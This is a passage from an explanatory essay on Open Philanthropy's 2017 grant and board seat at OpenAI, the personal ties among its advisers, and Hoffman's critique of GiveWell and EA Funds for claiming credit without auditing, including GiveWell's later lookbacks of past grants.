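Little is known about how Karnofsky used the board seat. Moskovitz said Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but he was unsure what more he could legally share. Someone else in the discussion remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a second-hand account of unspecified changes is weak evidence that the $30 million was well spent.

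The trial produced one specific example. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over whether to turn it into a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk about a conversation with Altman. According to The Verge, Altman had told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The account is third-hand, but it suggests that Karnofsky objected to an important decision and was prepared to use Open Philanthropy's money to change it.

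OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half, but Karnofsky was at most one influence among several. The negotiations had broken down mainly because Musk wanted control, and Altman said at the time that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In March 2019, with Karnofsky still on the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit company that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit.

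Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant had been largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, which he considered separate from boosting the laboratory. The two can't be entirely separate, though, because Open Philanthropy paid for its part in those decisions with money that OpenAI could spend on anything.

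Open Philanthropy kept some influence after Karnofsky left the board. Helen Toner, who had worked there, joined the board in September 2021, as OpenAI (2021) announced. Wikipedia's *Helen Toner* says that Karnofsky invited her to replace him. By then she was director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up with a $55 million grant.

Toner's experience shows how little a director might be told, even about the most consequential product launch in OpenAI's history. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports her testimony that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Karnofsky, her predecessor, had planned weekly visits and may have seen more than she did.

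The board still had some power. In 2023 it dismissed Altman, after Sutskever approached Toner with serious concerns about him and the directors lost confidence in his honesty. Altman soon returned to lead the company, and Toner lost her seat. In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. His position is probably the closest anyone has since come to the role that Open Philanthropy planned for Karnofsky, but Christiano does not represent a donor.

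### Personal ties

Christiano also contributed to the original grant's apparent conflict of interest. He and Dario Amodei were the two advisers who worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, and Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. So people with a stake in the answer had helped judge which laboratories were most promising.

Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for disclosing all this on the grant page. But disclosure does not make the advice independent, and ideally Open Philanthropy would have asked someone without such ties to make the decision. The advisers turned out to be right that OpenAI would be important. Their friendships are more of a problem for judgments that outsiders could not easily test, such as how far OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values and how much they would listen to a new director.

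Hoffman did not mention these ties in his essay on the board seat. His objections would also apply to a funder with no friends at OpenAI, because it would still be lending its name to the laboratory or helping it grow.

By 2021 Karnofsky's family ties had shifted from OpenAI to a competitor, Anthropic, which Daniela Amodei co-founded. He left OpenAI's board that year. He and Amodei are now married, and in 2025 he went to work at Anthropic, where she is president. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he was "not exactly a neutral party" on the company's merits. He joined partly because people would not see him as independent even if he worked for a nonprofit, and he thought they would be right not to.

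### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the partnership every year. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. At the end of the three years, it would renew the grant only if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one.

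Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any of these reviews. In April 2024 its grant page still described them as plans and recorded no renewal. It had promised only to carry out the reviews, and may have done so privately. But a public answer to the question about concrete differences would have been the best evidence on whether the seat was worth having, and it could have been brief enough to protect OpenAI's secrets. Open Philanthropy also does not appear to have continued giving $10 million a year, as Kelsey suggested it might. TechCrunch lists no gift from it after 2019, and by then OpenAI could raise a hundred times as much from Microsoft.

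## Whether effective altruist institutions had earned the trust they asked for

In his third essay, Hoffman asked what Open Philanthropy had done to justify its confidence that it could improve OpenAI. He thought it had won people's trust and then treated that trust as an achievement. He wrote that effective altruism had reached the same stage as a three-year-old girl whose parents had given her a behaviour chart, on which she could earn stickers for things like eating vegetables and going to sleep on time. One morning her parent found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting praise for having so many.

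### The moral confidence game

Hoffman used "confidence game" for any situation in which someone wins others' confidence and uses it to attract more investment. In a Ponzi scheme, for instance, the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so the scheme looks profitable as long as new money arrives. Bernie Madoff kept one going for decades by promising a believable return of about 10 percent a year and turning some clients away.

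Hoffman then applied the idea to credit for achievement. Someone who wants to run a large institution normally points to a smaller one they have run well. Other people can see only part of that record and have to take the rest on trust, so an applicant with a little visible success can claim to have had much more. In a moral confidence game, people treat past promises and past trust as a track record that justifies more trust. The usual protection is an audit. Hoffman quoted the writer Daniel Davies, who warned that companies get bad forecasts if they never compare finished projects with the original projections.

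Hoffman did not accuse anyone of fraud. His example of a harmless confidence game was Social Security, the American pension system. Its trust fund holds the government's own bonds, so pensions really depend on future taxes. Some readers found the pages on Ponzi schemes needlessly hostile. Another reader thought those pages made the essay less inflammatory by explaining how such a scheme could arise without bad intentions.

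In Hoffman's account, GiveWell started by choosing among existing charities, which only required it to know better than other donors. GiveWell Labs then developed new programmes with the groups it funded, because many promising fields had no projects ready to fund. This required the judgment of someone who could found a charity. With the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy bought a seat on the organisation's board before it had any particular programme in mind, and Hoffman took this as a claim to know better than the people in charge. GiveWell's reputation had helped launch GiveWell Labs, whose work had helped justify the board seat, but as far as he knew nobody had checked whether GiveWell's charities had saved as many lives as it predicted.

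A LessWrong reader objected that a director can be useful by bringing a different view, even without knowing better than the managers. Hoffman found this plausible, and added that the more unreasonable you think the managers are, the more you must expect to influence them through control rather than discussion.

### What GiveWell had checked

GiveWell estimated each charity's cost-effectiveness in advance, mostly from randomised trials, and checked that the charity was doing the work. But Hoffman noted that when GiveWell reported its own impact, it counted website visits and the money donors gave on its advice. Both measure how much people trusted GiveWell.

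Hoffman's main example was VillageReach, a charity that worked on health logistics in Mozambique and was GiveWell's top recommendation from 2009 until late 2011. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and donors sent it over $2 million on GiveWell's advice, enough to save 2,000 lives at that price. GiveWell later told Hoffman by email that it had found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt the success of its pilot project, so it had not prioritized a full assessment. But on its public page about VillageReach, GiveWell said it had dropped the charity because the charity had limited room for more funding. GiveWell also still counted the $2 million on its impact page, and Hoffman thought it should have subtracted that money.

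GiveWell had published its doubts about the evidence in *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012), and a few days later it listed its own errors (GiveWell, 2012). VillageReach had compared Cabo Delgado, the province where it worked, with Niassa, where it did not. Immunisation had risen more in Cabo Delgado, but it had also risen a lot in Niassa, and GiveWell had no record of asking why. One LessWrong reader who had donated to VillageReach had found it fairly easy to notice that GiveWell had changed its mind. Hoffman accepted that people who followed the blog at the time could have noticed, but wished it were easier for anyone looking back. His complaint about the impact page seems fair, because a total that includes abandoned recommendations is a poor measure of how much good the money did.

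GiveWell had also stopped commissioning outside reviews in August 2013. It cited their cost, the shortage of people able to do them and the scrutiny it was already receiving, and said it intended to resume them eventually. A year earlier, William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, had suggested that GiveWell pay two leading development economists to review its work.

A reader on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, replied that GiveWell had earned its credit by publishing its reasoning. The reader argued that donors who found the reasoning good could expect GiveWell to choose better than they would, even if they did not know how much good its choices had done. Hoffman answered that making work easy to audit is different from auditing it, and that many people seemed to infer one from the other. The reader admitted that it had never occurred to them to ask whether GiveWell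 audited itself.

Someone argued on Hoffman's blog that people gave GiveWell credit after judging its blog posts. Hoffman replied in 2019 that people were often surprised when he told them what GiveWell had never checked, so he doubted that many had judged for themselves. A later commenter, who had recruited researchers for MIRI, agreed, saying that many people in a community of careful people had assumed somebody else must have double-checked. But the commenter also thought that good public analysis is hard to fake and a reasonable sign of some kinds of competence. Even diligent readers, though, did not have all of GiveWell's research. On its page of mistakes, GiveWell (2024) lists a failure, ongoing since 2016, to publish all its relevant research on charitable programmes, and a failure to publish charity reviews from 2017 to 2019.

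As Open Philanthropy's funder, Good Ventures knew much more than the public. One reader compared it to a diner who first tries a restaurant because of its reputation and goes back because the food was good. Hoffman replied that a diner can taste the food, while a donor who follows bad advice may never find out. The reader thought Good Ventures could find out, because it could question the staff and see within about two years how most grants had turned out, before spending a tenth of its money. This answer is good for grants with measurable results but less convincing for a board seat at an AI laboratory.

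### The malaria data

GiveWell had for years recommended the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell had evidence that the nets arrived and that people used them. In 2016 AMF also shared figures on malaria cases, but thought they were too poor to show real trends. GiveWell did not analyse the figures closely, and decided to stop following AMF's efforts to collect such data. Hoffman took this to mean that GiveWell had given up checking whether AMF's nets reduced malaria.

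The essayist Gwern Branwen called this "an unfair gotcha" in the comments on Hoffman's essay. Branwen argued that researchers run randomised trials because malaria can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to nets. If cases rose after a distribution, nobody should conclude that nets had stopped working, so the figures could not change any decision and were not worth studying. Hoffman found it hard to believe that nets could have a clear effect in trials but usually no visible effect when a charity distributed them on a large scale. He had seen no sign that GiveWell had calculated whether the data were too noisy to show an effect.

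GiveWell has since done much of what Hoffman wanted. Net campaigns reached the provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after, while allowing for the general decline in child deaths. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell's Alex Cohen said the organization had expected net campaigns to cut child mortality by about 25 percent and had found a reduction very close to that.

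According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, which accompany a $276 million grant for nets in the same country, mortality was 16 percent lower among children born in the year after a campaign, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result is consistent with a 25 percent reduction but also with no effect. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a campaign together (p = 0.021).

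Gwern was right that the effect is hard to see. If a careful comparison based on a national survey can only just detect it, AMF's raw case counts would probably have shown little. But GiveWell could do better than give up, as Hoffman argued. Cohen said GiveWell could have done this kind of analysis earlier but lacked the staff, and that an AI coding tool had made the work easier.

### GiveWell's lookbacks

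GiveWell published its first two systematic reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, in July 2025. An employee wrote in the comments under *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) that GiveWell had reviewed charities' performance and major failures before, but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now". Hoffman's central complaint about GiveWell was therefore correct when he made it, and remained so for another eight years. The table gives the results of these two lookbacks and of three that GiveWell discussed in 2026.

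| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What the lookback found |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to families who vaccinate their children, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers at water points, mainly East Africa | About half of people using them | About a sixth using them |
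| AMF: bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child mortality down about 25 percent | About as cost-effective as expected, or slightly more |
| Results for Development: help with the supply of amoxicillin, Tanzania | Better supply in health facilities | Supply up from about 50 to 90 percent, though it might have risen anyway |

GiveWell's predictions were wrong by a factor of about two for one grant and five for another. The $17 million New Incentives grant cost roughly $2,200 per death averted, instead of the predicted $4,000 or so. The $5.5 million part of the Helen Keller grant that GiveWell reviewed cost about $12,000 per death averted, instead of the predicted $2,500. A donor who had treated the original estimates as a record of lives saved would have been badly misled about the vitamin A grant.

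Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers are the best argument for audits. Hoffman had accepted that GiveWell at least knew whether charities were doing the work. Evidence Action's routine monitoring showed many people chlorinating their water, but a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded, found far fewer. GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat Evidence Action's surveys. It concluded that Evidence Action's surveyors had probably departed from the written instructions when choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell did not renew the grant, and Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and shrinking it in Kenya and Uganda.

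Most of the lookbacks still fall far short of counting lives saved. The 7,900 figure comes from the same kind of model as the original 4,300, with better information about costs and enrolment. GiveWell has no new trial testing whether New Incentives reduces deaths. It also had to correct its calculations within two weeks of publishing them, after finding that it had underestimated the deaths averted by all its grants to New Incentives by nearly half.

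Outsiders can find such errors too. The Happier Lives Institute replicated GiveWell's analysis and reported in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* that GiveWell attributed 34 percent of the benefit of bed nets to the extra income that protected children would earn as adults. This implied that nets raised incomes four times as cost-effectively as giving people cash, which the institute found suspicious. GiveWell has relied more on criticism from its own staff. According to *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, an internal review in 2023 found four mistakes in GiveWell's work on its top charities. By GiveWell's rough estimate, the review led to $37 million in grants it would not otherwise have made in 2024 and prevented another $20 million. The review was not the independent evaluation that MacAskill had asked for.

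### "Drowning children are rare"

In 2019 Hoffman used GiveWell's numbers to attack Peter Singer's famous argument for giving. Singer, a philosopher, asks his students to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. They agree that they would have to wade in, even if their clothes got wet, and Singer argues that people in rich countries can save distant children almost as cheaply. In *Drowning children are rare*, Hoffman replied that there could not be many such children. About 10 million people a year died of infections, malnutrition and the complications of pregnancy and birth. Even if charities could prevent all of these deaths at $5,000 each, the total would be $50 billion a year, which he thought the Gates Foundation alone could afford for at least a year. He concluded that either the big foundations were hoarding money while millions died, or there were far fewer chances to save lives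 cheaply than people claimed.

Jeff Kaufman (2019), an effective altruist, answered in *There's Lots More To Do* that preventing these deaths is only one way to help. Giving $1,000 to each of the billion poorest people would cost $1 trillion, far more than any foundation has. He also saw no reason to stop at $5,000 per life. He thought a well-off effective altruist might reasonably keep giving until saving a life cost closer to $100,000, and noted that the American government values a life at about $9 million.

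Kaufman's reply is a good reason to keep giving, but it does not support the claim that lives are cheap to save. He agreed that the drowning child thought experiment leads people to expect much lower costs than they will find. But Hoffman's dilemma is too stark. A charity may be able to save its next life for $5,000 but be unable to save ten million lives at $5,000 each, as Hoffman recognised when he called the assumption generous. GiveWell's estimates can therefore be honest and still give a false impression if a charity campaign presents them as the price of any life.

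### EA Funds

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had grown out of Giving What We Can, launched EA Funds, which let donors leave the choice of where their money went to a fund manager. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell managed the global health fund, and Open Philanthropy staff managed the other three. Lewis Bollard ran the animal welfare fund, and Nick Beckstead ran the funds for the long-term future and the effective altruism community. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, which the community fund could support. CEA said it chose the managers because it respected GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's evaluations most, and because the managers knew which funding gaps Open Philanthropy would leave.

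Hoffman thought this completed a change in what the movement asked of donors. In 2009 Giving What We Can had simply argued that money goes further in poor countries and named some charities. Now CEA was asking people to trust the experts it trusted, most of whom already worked for a billionaire's grantmaker. He had no objection while CEA described the funds as a response to demand. But in early April 2017 Giving What We Can's website recommended them "as the highest impact option for donors", and only later changed this to "most donors". Hoffman had also written that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, promoted the funds by email. He corrected the paragraph after Robert Wiblin, who wrote the charity's newsletter, told him that the newsletter had not mentioned them.

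Hoffman ended the essay with seven claims and invited readers to dispute each one separately. He argued that only bad programmes need to distort the story people tell about them, and that moral confidence games are one such distortion. He counted the OpenAI grant and EA Funds as examples of the game because both showed effective altruists moving from evaluating other people's effectiveness to assuming their own. He proposed that organisations run narrow projects they could defend directly, and give more responsibility to capable outsiders. Giving What We Can, for example, should go back to global poverty, and if its leaders no longer believed in that, they should offer the name to someone who did. He suggested the development economist Chris Blattman as the kind of person who might run a fund.

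Aceso Under Glass doubted the first claim, because many donors will not listen to a complicated truth, however good the charity. Hoffman thought that charities which exaggerate a little will eventually lose to people who exaggerate without shame, and will find it harder to explain a change of mind because they never gave their real reasons. Another reader pointed out that Blattman himself had donated to the Democratic National Committee, which few effective altruists would consider a good use of money.

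Alexander Gordon-Brown, a member of Giving What We Can, corrected Hoffman's history. The organisation had dropped global poverty from its pledge in December 2014, so leaders who cared more about other causes were not asking others to do anything they would not do themselves. He also thought that people who give away a tenth of their income can support each other whatever causes they choose. He and his housemate both worked in finance in order to donate, but the housemate cared most about AI risk. Hoffman replied that in practice the movement still attracted people with one cause and then asked them to fund another. CEA's introduction to effective altruism was mostly about poverty and the need for evidence, yet its donation button led to EA Funds, where two of the four choices amounted to trusting Beckstead's judgment. The change to the pledge does not really answer this, because Hoffman's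 complaint was about what newcomers expected.

About a year after the launch, Hoffman looked for evidence of what the funds had achieved. He found lists of grants and amounts, and when he asked CEA for more, it referred him to the same pages. Later in 2018, CEA replaced Beckstead with committees, and most of their members did not work for Open Philanthropy. This partly implemented Hoffman's last remedy, although the new managers still came largely from within the movement.

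### Who answers to whom

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has remained the movement's main funder, and many effective altruists believe it owes them some explanation of its actions. Moskovitz does not entirely agree. In a forum discussion in early 2025, he wrote that making Open Philanthropy accountable to the community was difficult both in theory and in practice. He thought it was also hard to hold the community accountable to Open Philanthropy, which could withdraw funding after someone behaved badly but could not prevent the behaviour.

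The participant who had started that discussion gave an example of the confusion this causes. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement, collapsed in 2022. The participant had assumed that leading effective altruists had vetted FTX's charitable fund, but later learned that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance and that nobody had been responsible for vetting the fund. CEA was in no position to do it, because it had taken money from FTX and Bankman-Fried had once sat on its board.
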